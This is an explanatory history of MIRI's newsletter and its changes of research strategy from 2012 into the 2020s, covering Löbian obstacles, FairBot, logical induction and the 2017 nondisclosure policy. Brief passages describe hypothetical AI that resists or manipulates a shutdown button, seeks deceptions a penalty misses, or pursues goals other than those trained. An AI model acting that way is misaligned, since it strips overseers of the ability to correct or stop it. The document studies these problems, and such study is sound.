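# The MIRI Newsletter, 2013–2025, as a record of MIRI's changes of strategy

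## What the newsletter is and who produced it

The MIRI Newsletter is the regular bulletin of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human artificial intelligence. MIRI began the newsletter in July 2012, under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute, and was still sending it out in March 2026. MIRI emails it to subscribers and keeps the back issues on its blog. In those years MIRI changed its mind several times about how to reduce the danger, and the newsletter records what its staff were doing throughout.

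Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend; MIRI earlier called its version of this problem "Friendly AI". The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) briefly argues that an AI that improves itself and builds its own robots could displace human civilization without malice, as a side effect of using up the carbon, oxygen or physical space that people need to live.

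### MIRI before 2013

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, founded the institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They called it the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, after the idea that smarter-than-human machines will bring a sudden break in history. Their first aim was close to the opposite of MIRI's present one. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, recalls in its January 2024 strategy post that the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. After looking into the alignment problem, Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003.

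The turn was probably less sharp than that date suggests. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology on the Timelines wiki, Yudkowsky released *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, and the institute's tax filings stated from the start that its mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". So for a few years, building the AI and making it safe were one project. The institute was also developing a programming language, Flare, to help build such an AI, but cancelled it in 2003.

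From about 2006 to 2012, the institute worked mainly on gathering people. It held the first Singularity Summit, a public conference on advanced AI and other technologies, at Stanford University in May 2006, and then held it yearly. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on reasoning, known as the Sequences, and in February 2009 started Less Wrong, an online forum that became one of the institute's main recruiting grounds. The institute also ran rationality workshops, meant to teach people to notice their own biases and make better decisions. In 2012 it spun off this training as a separate nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality.

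The newsletter began as one of several organizational improvements under Luke Muehlhauser, who arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. His review of his first year, in MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), lists it alongside a donor database and better accounting. The institute was also under outside pressure. In May 2012, according to Timelines, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell published a long post on why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. Two months later Muehlhauser (2012) opened the first issue of "our new monthly newsletter" with a $150,000 matching fund for donations. His letter was followed by a list of goals achieved, including a web page of tax forms and internal policies. The issue does not mention Karnofsky's criticism. The newsletter was written for supporters and donors from the start, and is best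 read with that in mind.

### From letters to lists to campaign bulletins

The early issues resemble a small club's magazine. Each opens with greetings from the executive director, followed by short articles with their own headlines and regular features on a donor, a volunteer or a Summit video. The closing news items range well beyond AI. *November 2012 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2012) points readers to stories about a genome study, self-driving cars in California and a flying robot modelled on a honey bee's brain.

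By mid-2014 most of this had gone. *MIRI’s June 2014 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2014) kept the salutation and the signature but cut the letter to two lines of thanks for a fundraiser and sorted everything else into lists of research, news and other updates. In the last issue he signed, *June 2015 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser (2015) told readers that he was leaving for a research post at GiveWell, which had declined to recommend the institute in 2012, and that Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, would succeed him.

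The newsletter stopped carrying a director's letter when the director left. In *July 2015 Newsletter*, Bensinger (2015) introduced himself as MIRI's outreach coordinator and said that he would be keeping readers up to date. Rob Bensinger's author page on the blog lists no earlier newsletter. He arranged the issue as research updates, general updates, and news and links. This format is quick to read, but it gives major and minor items the same prominence. For example, an advertisement for an office manager comes directly before the news that MIRI had a new executive director.

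The news section narrowed as the field grew, and topics such as honey bees had disappeared from it well before July 2017. An issue from that month linked to papers from the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI and to a careers guide for AI policy (MIRI, 2017). The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, reposted the issue on its site. MIRI's archive has one issue for each month from May to October 2019, and most of them open directly with "Updates" and links to papers and forum posts.

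Publication stopped after July 2022 and resumed in April 2024. Harlan Stewart announced the return in *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) and said he would lead the newsletter alongside Bensinger. Stewart had taught mathematics and programming and had worked at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The blog also lists him as author of the next three issues. Those issues had a still plainer format, with two headings, "MIRI updates" and "News and links".

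MIRI began numbering issues soon afterwards. Its *September 2024 Newsletter* (2024) still had a month for a title, but MIRI (2025) headed the February 2025 issue "MIRI Newsletter #121". That issue has no note on where the count begins. One issue a month from July 2012 to July 2022 would make 121, even without the 2024 issues, so either MIRI missed several months or it started counting later than the first issue. The pace had dropped to five issues in about thirteen months by the time number 125 came out in March 2026, following number 124 on 2 December 2025.

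Number 125, by contrast, opened with an appeal to buy tickets for a documentary, *The AI Doc*. MIRI explained that a strong opening weekend would get the film into more cinemas. Readers could also host a viewing party or buy out a whole theatre, possibly with MIRI's financial help. The issue also covered translations of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a protest march in San Francisco and a meeting with a senator. The only research items were a podcast appearance in which a staff member discusses his work and a plain-language summary of an existing report. Alana Horowitz Friedman, a new member of the communications staff, signed the issue with Bensinger, whose name appears in the newsletter from 2015 to 2026. They promised to continue the regular newsletter every quarter, alongside a new channel for news and analysis.

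### The December 2012 issue

The December 2012 issue is a natural starting point for a history of MIRI's changes of strategy because it explicitly announced one. Muehlhauser called it the biggest shift in the institute's operations since the Summit began in 2006. The institute had sold the Summit to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley school for business leaders and entrepreneurs, and a separate organization now handled rationality training. He wrote that the institute had worked largely on movement-building for twelve years, through the Summit, Less Wrong and other programmes, and that it was now time to say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He reasoned that the community had grown large enough to supply qualified researchers, if the institute could afford to hire them.

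The issue was also a fundraising appeal. Several large donors had offered to match every gift made by 5 January 2013, up to $115,000. Most of the proceeds of the Summit would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" and could not pay for daily operations. Muehlhauser described a week-long workshop in November as an example of what research might look like. Four people worked on a single mathematical problem there, and they estimated that their result was equivalent to one to three papers.

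The only reason the newsletter gave for the institute's change of name was "to reduce brand confusion". Supporters did not learn from it that the institute had sold its old name. Singularity University (2012) announced in its press release of 6 December that it was acquiring the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org. In the following issue of the newsletter, Muehlhauser wrote that Singularity University had first approached the institute in late 2011, so the sale had been a possibility for a year before subscribers read about the pivot. Neither the newsletters nor the press release gives the price.

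The appeal succeeded, though more slowly than planned. By the January issue, donors had given $93,000 and the deadline had moved to 20 January. MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) reported that the 45-day drive had met its goal and raised $230,000, including matching money. It does not mention the extension, which a reader would notice only by comparing all three issues.

### How far the archive can be trusted

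MIRI's newsletter archive goes back to July 2012, but its oldest pages differ slightly from what subscribers received. The clearest example is the January 2013 issue, which includes a request for gifts before 20 January and so must have gone out before then. Yet the archived page uses the name "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" throughout, even in a quotation from the web page of a radio programme on which a former researcher had been a guest. MIRI (2013) announced that name only on 30 January.

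Someone at MIRI almost certainly went through the old pages after the change of name, replaced the old name with the new one, and missed some places. The older issues rule out the possibility that the staff had started using the new name early. In the web copy of the July 2012 issue, six months before the announcement, Muehlhauser greets friends of the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", but the old initials "SI" remain elsewhere in the issue. The issue ends with an email address at intelligence.org, a domain where MIRI (2013) opened its website on 28 February 2013. The November 2012 copy has the new name in the greeting and the old one in most of the articles. MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012), the blog post behind the December appeal, uses the new name in its first sentence but later lists a change of name among the plans for the coming months.

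The December 2012 issue can be checked for edits beyond changed names, because a subscriber forwarded the emailed version to several discussion groups on 18 December 2012, where it is still available. Its text matches MIRI's web copy almost word for word, including the sentence about the pivot, and both keep the old name. The only substantive addition to the web copy is a note above an item on a study of AI forecasts, warning that the study's findings rest on a dataset error. The emailed version, the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), reports those findings without reservation, saying that experts seemed no better than laypeople at predicting AI and that many predictions put it 15 to 25 years away. The note is undated, so the page doesn't show when MIRI's readers first learned of the mistake.

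The archive has well over a hundred issues, and one match doesn't show that the rest match too. But the changes visible in the early pages are all names, contact details or corrections, and none makes a past plan look wiser than it was. The archive is good evidence for what MIRI announced and roughly when, but it isn't reliable for dating when a term came into use.

Stewart made corrections publicly. In MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) he wrote, based on a Politico article, that some leading AI companies appeared not to be honouring voluntary agreements from an AI safety summit. The next day he added a dated note at the top of the issue, which quoted the sentence and said that he was now highly uncertain what the companies had promised, or whether they had broken any promise. MIRI's *July 2024 Newsletter* (2024) has a similar note, dated 15 July, about an interview with Yudkowsky that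 Stewart had thought was new. A reader of MIRI's forum copy had pointed out that it was a year old. This time Stewart removed the item, and the note is the only trace of it in the issue.

### Newsletter items and strategy posts

When MIRI's leaders change course, they usually explain why at length in a separate post, which this report calls a strategy post. The newsletter then runs an item of a few lines with a link. Bourgon's post of January 2024, for example, is several thousand words long. He reviews the institute's past plans, says which failed, gives the evidence that changed the leadership's mind, and includes a footnote in which a senior colleague disagrees with the decision.

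The newsletter and the strategy posts can contradict each other. Subscribers read in December 2012 that the institute had argued "since our founding in 2000" that self-improving AI was a threat to human existence. Bourgon writes that the founders were hurrying to build such an AI in 2000 because they believed it would be good. His version is more credible, because the organization had no obvious reason to invent an error and its early projects fit his account. Muehlhauser summarizes the same period as twelve years of movement-building and leaves out the attempt to build AI. A strategy post has its own bias, because its author writes with hindsight and has a new plan to justify. The newsletter was at least written before anyone knew how the plan would turn out. In December 2012 the plan was research, but Muehlhauser did not publish a strategy post specifying what kind until the following April.

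## Mathematics workshops and published research, 2013–2016

### The decisions of April 2013

In *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, MIRI (2013) announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and move its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI. Staff had spent dozens of hours on planning between January and March, with advice from more than twenty outsiders.

The case for cutting outreach was that others could do it better. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had stepped up its outreach, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge was beginning to do the same, and both had more prestige than MIRI. Muehlhauser also doubted that further outreach would add much.

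Some problems in Friendly AI were already clear enough for a mathematician to start work, but others, such as how to extrapolate human values, were so confusing that nobody could yet state them precisely. Muehlhauser hoped that the vague ones would eventually become mathematical, as the idea of information did when Claude Shannon defined it in the 1940s. He also expected mathematics to attract academic attention faster than AI strategy, because a mathematician can enjoy a well-stated problem without sharing MIRI's views on AI, while strategy papers rest on several assumptions that other researchers may reject. His evidence was that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, had commented on a draft within hours of MIRI posting it. This single case shows that the draft interested a mathematician, but not that it would make AI safer.

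MIRI planned to do the work at small workshops. The first, in November 2012, had four participants, and the second, with twelve, was under way when the post appeared. Muehlhauser expected later workshops to have four to eight participants and cost about $5,000 each. At that price, MIRI could try different formats and people and find out what produced results before committing to salaries. He wrote that MIRI might or might not hire mathematicians in 2013.

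The April 2013 newsletter gave subscribers a more triumphant account. Muehlhauser wrote that "we have finally transformed ourselves into a research institute" and described a party in San Francisco to celebrate the "relaunch". He repeated the story about Gowers and linked to the strategy post, but did not mention the decision to cut outreach or the doubts about hiring. Other items in the issue give a better idea of MIRI's size. The executive assistant was leaving because a more technical institute no longer needed one full-time, and several papers were held up by a lack of volunteer proofreaders.

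### Löb's theorem and AI that builds AI

At the party, a visiting mathematician, Qiaochu Yuan, explained the "Löbian obstacle", the problem that dominated MIRI's early workshops. It concerns an AI that rewrites itself or builds a successor. If the AI's makers have taken care to make it safe, they will want it to build only safe successors.

The obstacle comes from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. Let S be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □φ for the statement, expressed inside S, that S has a proof of φ. Löb proved that if S proves "□φ → φ", then S proves φ. So S can prove "if φ has a proof in S, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ itself. For example, if S proved this for "0 = 1", it would also prove "0 = 1" and so be inconsistent. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove in general that its own proofs are reliable.

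Suppose an AI takes an action only after proving in system S that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to build a successor with the same rule and system.

1. The parent can prove that the successor will take an action only if S has a proof that the action is safe.
2. To approve the successor, the parent must get from "S has a proof that this action is safe" to "this action is safe", for every action that the successor might take.
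3. By Löb's theorem, S proves that step only for actions that S can already prove safe.

So the parent cannot approve the successor's reasoning in general, even though the two reason identically. It would have to prove each possible action safe in advance, and a successor whose every action the parent can check beforehand is hardly smarter than the parent. A system can prove that a weaker one is reliable, so the parent could build a successor that uses a weaker system. But *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains that each generation would then be mathematically weaker than the last.

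It is less clear whether this matters for real AI. Tools that check ordinary software also run into limits of logic, and engineers cope by letting a tool return "unsure" and then trying a different program. MIRI's problem is worse, because the obvious argument fails even when the successor is an exact copy of the agent. But the problem arises only for an agent that requires proof. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, accepted that practical systems would have to reason under uncertainty, but replied that many of the same difficulties carried over to early probabilistic logics. Demski (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, instead credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and sketches positive results for agents that maximize expected utility.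 If those results hold up, the obstacle came mostly from the simplified model MIRI had chosen to study.

### Probability in place of truth

The result that Gowers saw came from the November 2012 workshop, with the Berkeley researcher Paul Christiano as lead author. It starts from a theorem of Alfred Tarski, who showed in the 1930s that an expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which is true if it is false and false if it is true. The usual remedies are to discuss truth only in a second language or to accept that some sentences are neither true nor false. In the passage that MIRI printed in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), Christiano and his co-authors propose instead that a language can contain its own probability function even though it cannot contain its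 own truth predicate.

Write P(φ) for the probability that the system assigns to a sentence φ, and P('φ') for the system's own name for that number. The reflection principle is that, for all a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

Under the reflection principle, if the probability of a sentence φ lies strictly between two bounds, the system is certain that it does. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the system gives it 29%, the system is certain that its probability is below 30%. That is what the sentence asserts, so its probability should be 100%, a contradiction. If the system gives it 31%, the system is certain that the sentence is false, so its probability should be zero, which is also a contradiction. The probability must therefore be exactly 30%. Because the principle covers only strict inequalities,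 the system can be certain that the figure is between 29.99% and 30.01% but remains uncertain about which side of 30% it falls on. This avoids Tarski's paradox, but it means the system can describe its own probabilities only to within a margin, though that margin can be made as small as desired.

Christiano's group used a fixed-point theorem to prove that a probability assignment of this kind exists, but did not show how to compute one. A Less Wrong reader pointed out that the main theorem, as printed in the draft, was trivial because it covered only sentences that do not mention P. A co-author replied that a symbol was missing and that the proof established the stronger claim.

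In the April newsletter, Muehlhauser quoted Yudkowsky's account of how the group spent a week proving that version after version of the idea could not work, until they found one that might. He left out the next paragraph, in which Yudkowsky warned that the Löbian obstacle was still unresolved and that MIRI needed a computable version and a worked example of an agent using it. Muehlhauser wrote that the result "may lead to a solution", so he did not mislead anyone, but subscribers could not have known how much it still lacked.

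### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem was more helpful in game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Standard theory therefore predicts that rational players who meet only once will both defect. Since the 1980s, several economists and computer scientists had studied a variant in which the players are computer programs that can read each other's code.

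The known way to get cooperation was a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. This is safe but brittle, since two such programs written in different programming languages would defect against each other. At the April 2013 workshop, Patrick LaVictoire and others worked on a more flexible approach. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the simplest version FairBot. It searches for a proof, in ordinary arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it.

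The outcome when FairBot plays another FairBot is hard to guess, because each cooperates only if it proves that the other cooperates. If they simulated each other instead, they would never finish. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates and B the statement that the second does.

- The second program cooperates if there is a proof of A, so □A → B. Likewise, □B → A.
- A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so □(A and B) → (A and B).
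- Arithmetic can prove that last line. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".

Each program finds the proof it searches for, and both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev had proved this earlier in an unpublished draft. The two programs need not be copies of each other, and within limits they can use different formal systems.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could gain by defecting. Barasz and his colleagues designed a second program, PrudentBot, to correct this weakness. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. However, they found several obstacles to defining a best possible program. A real program cannot search through every proof, so Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved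 a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited memory and speed.

Muehlhauser's strategy of seeking academic attention had its most visible success in this line of work. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published Critch's theorem in 2019, according to the references in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). FairBot and its proof also appear in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a paper from well outside MIRI.

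### The July 2013 issue and Wei Dai's objection

Muehlhauser (2013) presented the cooperation result to subscribers in the July newsletter. He also reported that MIRI had moved to downtown Berkeley, was holding the third workshop in the series, with two more to come in September and December, and had started a fundraiser in which major donors would match gifts up to $200,000. He listed six new research papers as evidence that MIRI had "hit the ground running". Four dealt with logic or decision theory, one was a study by Yudkowsky of how fast a self-improving AI might advance, and one was a survey of proposals for handling the risks of AGI.

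He described the newest papers by reprinting their abstracts, so the research items are franker than his letters. In the abstract of their paper on the Löbian obstacle, for instance, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff say they avoid the obstacle by "technical methods" that leave the underlying puzzles "only partially addressed".

Some of MIRI's closest readers thought it had chosen the wrong subject. In a 2013 Less Wrong discussion, Wei Dai, whose work on decision theory MIRI's researchers drew on, argued that MIRI was neglecting strategy, meaning the study of how AI is likely to develop and what to do about it. He thought that building a Friendly AI was even harder than MIRI believed, and that an almost-Friendly AI might turn out worse than an indifferent one. He also worried that interesting public problems would attract people who cared only about the technical side and might advance AI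 in general. He asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it later decided that the work was dangerous.

Muehlhauser replied that MIRI was working on strategy. It paid Carl Shulman to research it nearly full-time, and Muehlhauser himself wrote analyses and interviewed experts. But he argued that new insights were hard to come by because Yudkowsky, Shulman and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had already found most of the easy ones. Many of those had not been written down, though he had tried repeatedly to get them onto paper. He also expected the mathematical research to produce answers to strategic questions as a by-product, such as how hard Friendly AI is and which parts of it should be secret. When Dai asked what MIRI had learned of this kind, he answered, "Very little so far; we haven't been doing this for long."

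Dai argued better about strategy. He pointed out that even if it is easy to get attention for mathematics, that is a reason to prefer it only if the attention does as much good as attention to other work. Muehlhauser put off answering until they could meet in person. Dai also thought it crazy that so few people knew the existing arguments, and Muehlhauser agreed. Muehlhauser's strongest point was that people often misjudge a problem until they try to solve it, which is a reason to do some mathematics but doesn't show how much to do.

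### From workshops to a research staff

That autumn, Muehlhauser led an issue with the news that Christiano and Yudkowsky would speak at Harvard and MIT about the workshop results. By March 2014, MIRI was moving from its experiment with cheap workshops to hiring permanent staff. In that month's newsletter, Muehlhauser reported in a single line that MIRI had hired four researchers, two of them for Friendly AI. He named none of the four, but the two Friendly AI researchers were Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares.

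According to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), Jed McCaleb, then a new donor, gave about $525,000 in 2013, which allowed the research programme to grow sooner than Muehlhauser had planned.

In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), Muehlhauser declared the new focus "tested and validated" and ready to scale. He meant that the workshops had produced progress in many areas with no sign of running out, and that AI researchers had begun to ask what they and their students could work on. This was a weak test, since MIRI judged its own progress. The plan admits that newcomers to the workshops struggled to contribute because they needed better tutorials and more time with the problems. MIRI now planned to invite mostly veterans, and to cut outreach and strategy research further.

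MIRI's results for 2014 were mixed. It released 14 technical papers and reports but held only one research workshop. By March 2015 it had four full-time technical researchers, up from one, and about 85 people had attended MIRIx workshops, which local groups organized with MIRI's support. But Muehlhauser judged that the research programme had grown less than he had wanted. MIRI also raised $1,237,557, short of its "stretch" goal of $1.7 million.

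### The agent foundations agenda

Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 report was MIRI's answer to researchers who wanted to know what to work on. It gave MIRI's research its lasting name, agent foundations. The term refers to the mathematical study of how an agent should reason about itself, its successors and the world it is part of. Soares and Fallenstein ask how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Most of the report is about the first question, because they thought it had the most problems that anyone could start on.

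Several of those problems grew out of the workshops, including the Löbian obstacle and the problem of how an agent should choose when other agents can predict its choice, which the cooperation result addresses. One problem about correction is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, but has no incentive to press the button itself or to prevent anyone from pressing it. Soares and Fallenstein observe that simply penalizing deception would not solve problems of this kind, because a clever agent would look for deceptions that the penalty does not cover.

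Soares and Fallenstein defend the whole approach with an analogy to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described how a machine could do it in principle, by searching a tree of possible moves. A full search is far too slow to use, but without that idea nobody could explain why a practical chess program works. MIRI wanted the equivalent of Shannon's idea for general intelligence. Soares and Fallenstein concede that engineers have often built things before anyone had the theory, but argue that theory should come first where mistakes could kill people. That is a good reason to want the theory early, but it doesn't show that a small group could produce it before others built the machines.

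The field was growing quickly by then, mostly through the work of people outside MIRI. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk brought the subject into the news. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought AI researchers together with people concerned about long-term risks. The institute later gave one of its larger grants to MIRI's agent foundations agenda.

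Soares succeeded Muehlhauser on 1 June 2015. Ten days later, he answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum and named policy and international coordination as the most neglected part of reducing existential risk. He feared that an arms race would make it much harder to ensure that anyone built an aligned AI, but MIRI's own work remained technical.

### Machine learning and logical induction

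In a question session on the same forum in October 2016, MIRI (2016) described two changes since the early workshops. Outreach was growing again in absolute terms, though staff still spent about six hours on research for every hour of outreach, and much of the outreach now consisted of talking to AI groups. MIRI was also dividing its research time between the 2014 agent foundations agenda and a new one, led by Jessica Taylor, on systems that learn from data. Taylor argued that such systems are concrete enough to think about clearly, and that work on them would be especially valuable if AGI came soon. Soares saw her agenda as the natural result of hiring people with their own views rather than a shift in strategy.

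The main result of the year came from the older agenda. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) deals with uncertainty about facts that reasoning alone could settle, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, that follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, and a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation.

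Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues treat probabilities as prices on a stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. Each day a reasoner sets prices while a slow process proves theorems. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently can make unlimited profits from those prices while risking only a limited amount of money. Some trader could exploit a persistent error in the prices, such as giving 90% to a class of statements that are true only half the time.

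"Logical Induction" gives an algorithm that meets this standard and proves that many other good properties follow from it. A logical inductor learns patterns among mathematical statements long before it can prove them. If it has no efficient way to predict the distant digits of π, it comes to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. It also learns accurate beliefs about its own beliefs and comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, while avoiding the paradoxes that had been an obstacle at the first workshops. Christiano's group had shown in 2013 only that a self-describing probability assignment exists, whereas Garrabrant's group had one that a computer could calculate, at least in principle.

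Logical induction is far too slow to use in practice, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical". Most of its guarantees hold only in the very long run, and it is not an agent, because it assigns probabilities but doesn't make decisions. It was still a real advance on a problem MIRI had already set itself. In 2015 Soares had named five open problems and hoped for serious progress on one of them within five years. He now counted logical induction as progress on two, or perhaps three.

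Outside opinion was divided. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, thought the result important and theoretically interesting. Reviewers for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, had been unimpressed by the preliminary work that led to it, and Open Philanthropy's research advisers doubted that this kind of mathematics was likely to matter for safety. Rob Bensinger listed these doubts himself in the question session and added that no leading decision theorist had publicly endorsed MIRI's work on decision theory.

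In the same session, someone asked for MIRI's biggest mistake of the past year. Soares answered that MIRI had probably spent too much time writing up results and research proposals, including *Logical Induction* and the machine learning agenda. The next year MIRI began a new line of research, most of which it never published.

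## Undisclosed research and its failure, 2017–2022

### What subscribers learned in 2017

The new line of research first appears in *2017 Updates and Strategy*, which MIRI posted on 30 April 2017. Senior staff had come to think that AGI might arrive sooner than they had expected, partly because DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players without any great conceptual advance. They planned to spend the year on some "very preliminary and exploratory" ideas and to keep this work private until at least late 2017. They were concerned that the ideas might help others build AGI faster, which would leave less time for alignment research. They also thought researchers could concentrate better if they did not have to weigh the dangers of publishing each result. Soares expected fewer public results that year. On a scale from 1 to 5, he gave MIRI 5 for its 2016 progress on logical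 uncertainty and related problems, and predicted 2 for 2017.

In the May newsletter, MIRI (2017) described the post as covering "changes to our AI forecasts and research priorities", outreach goals, a joint project with DeepMind and other news. Subscribers had to follow the link to learn that some of the research was now private. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) mentioned that research priorities had "shifted somewhat". MIRI linked this shift to staff changes. Four full-time researchers had joined and two had left, including Jessica Taylor, who had led the machine learning agenda.

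MIRI was much more specific about money. The July issue opened with news of a $1.01 million gift from an investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, the largest donation MIRI had received. In November, MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy had given only $500,000 in 2016, when MIRI still published most of its work, partly because it had trouble judging the technical quality of the research.

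In the December issue, MIRI told subscribers that it planned to double its research team in 2018 and 2019 and had hired its first engineers. In the related fundraising post, MIRI (2017) said it wanted about ten new research staff, mostly software engineers, and expected its budget to rise from about $1.9 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2019. A footnote in the post warned that "experiment" means "most things tried don't work". MIRI's *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018) reported that the fundraiser had raised $2.5 million from 341 donors. The largest gift, according to MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018), was $763,970 from Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum.

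### The 2017 research directions

In November 2018, about nineteen months after the first announcement, Soares (2018) described the programme in a long strategy post. The programme came from separate ideas by Soares, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. Fallenstein had begun a forerunner of the work about three years earlier.

Most modern AI depends on gradient descent, which adjusts a large set of numbers in small steps, each slightly improving the system's performance on some task. It works even if nobody understands how the finished system reaches its answers. Soares feared that this method would produce systems with the wrong goals, and he compared it to evolution. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to want things that merely used to go along with that, and so they invented birth control. Similarly, training an AI to achieve some goal might produce a system that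 pursues a different one.

MIRI mainly hoped to find a new basis for optimization that would be as widely applicable as gradient descent but easier to understand and align, though not necessarily as fast or efficient. Its researchers also tried to work out which parts of thinking could be made transparent without returning to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI, and they experimented with alignment problems deeper than any previously put into a computer environment. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with a strict type system, and often reasoned about it with type theory, the branch of logic underlying such systems.

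Soares disclosed little else about the content, and wrote that MIRI would not release technical details any time soon. He was more open about what the work needed, because the post was also a recruitment notice. Agent foundations had depended on an unusual kind of mathematician, but good engineers from many backgrounds could speed up the new research.

*On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) linked the post on Less Wrong, where a commenter, Charlie Steiner, doubted that any new kind of model could recognize pictures of cats without being very complicated. He suggested that one might instead build the model from reusable parts, each small enough for a person to understand. Soares had already conceded that MIRI's algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures soon. Without details of MIRI's research, outsiders could not tell whether it had an answer to Steiner or had not yet reached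 the problem.

### Deconfusion

Soares called the purpose of all this work, old and new, "deconfusion", which he defined as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of infinity. At ten, he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty, he was no longer confused, because later mathematicians had worked out coherent concepts that he could learn.

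Soares thought that the basic concepts of alignment were still in their 1700 state. AlphaGo, for instance, seems unable to take over the world however much computing power it has, because it reasons about a Go board and not about the real world. But he could not say exactly what "reasoning about the real world" means. Ancient people did so while believing in forest spirits, so it cannot require an accurate picture of physics.

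Deconfusion also explains why MIRI valued results that had no practical use. Logical induction excited Soares because nobody could have written down any theory of the kind a few years earlier, not because of the algorithm itself. He quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, as saying that without the concept of deconfusion, MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

Progress on deconfusion is hard to check, which is its weakness as a research goal. Soares admitted that for the time being people would have to recognize progress mostly from abstract arguments, with little support from working demonstrations. When MIRI published a theorem, outsiders could at least check the proof and argue about its importance, but under the new policy they could usually do neither.

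### The nondisclosure policy

Under a policy MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default", most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Soares said he was describing his own thinking rather than giving an argument that should convince everyone.

Soares argued in part that alignment research might accidentally speed up AI in general, and he used two analogies to explain when it would. Interval arithmetic uses upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, which makes errors easier to control but does not make computers faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, he thought it should publish them as widely as possible. But they might be more like probability theory, which is not enough by itself to recognize a cat but was central to discovering the methods that can. Soares thought it very hard to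 tell in advance which kind of discovery MIRI would make, and concluded that it should delay publication, perhaps for a very long time.

He also argued that secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers knew that their ideas could be dangerous, and many of them backed away from new ideas before considering the consequences. At retreats where everyone had agreed to keep discussions private, they reported thinking more freely and getting further in brainstorming sessions. These are self-reports from people who believed in the project, so they are weak evidence that the research improved, but they describe a real drawback of working in public. David Manheim, another Less Wrong commenter, recognized it from biosecurity, where researchers avoid discussing some defences in public because doing so might give attackers ideas.

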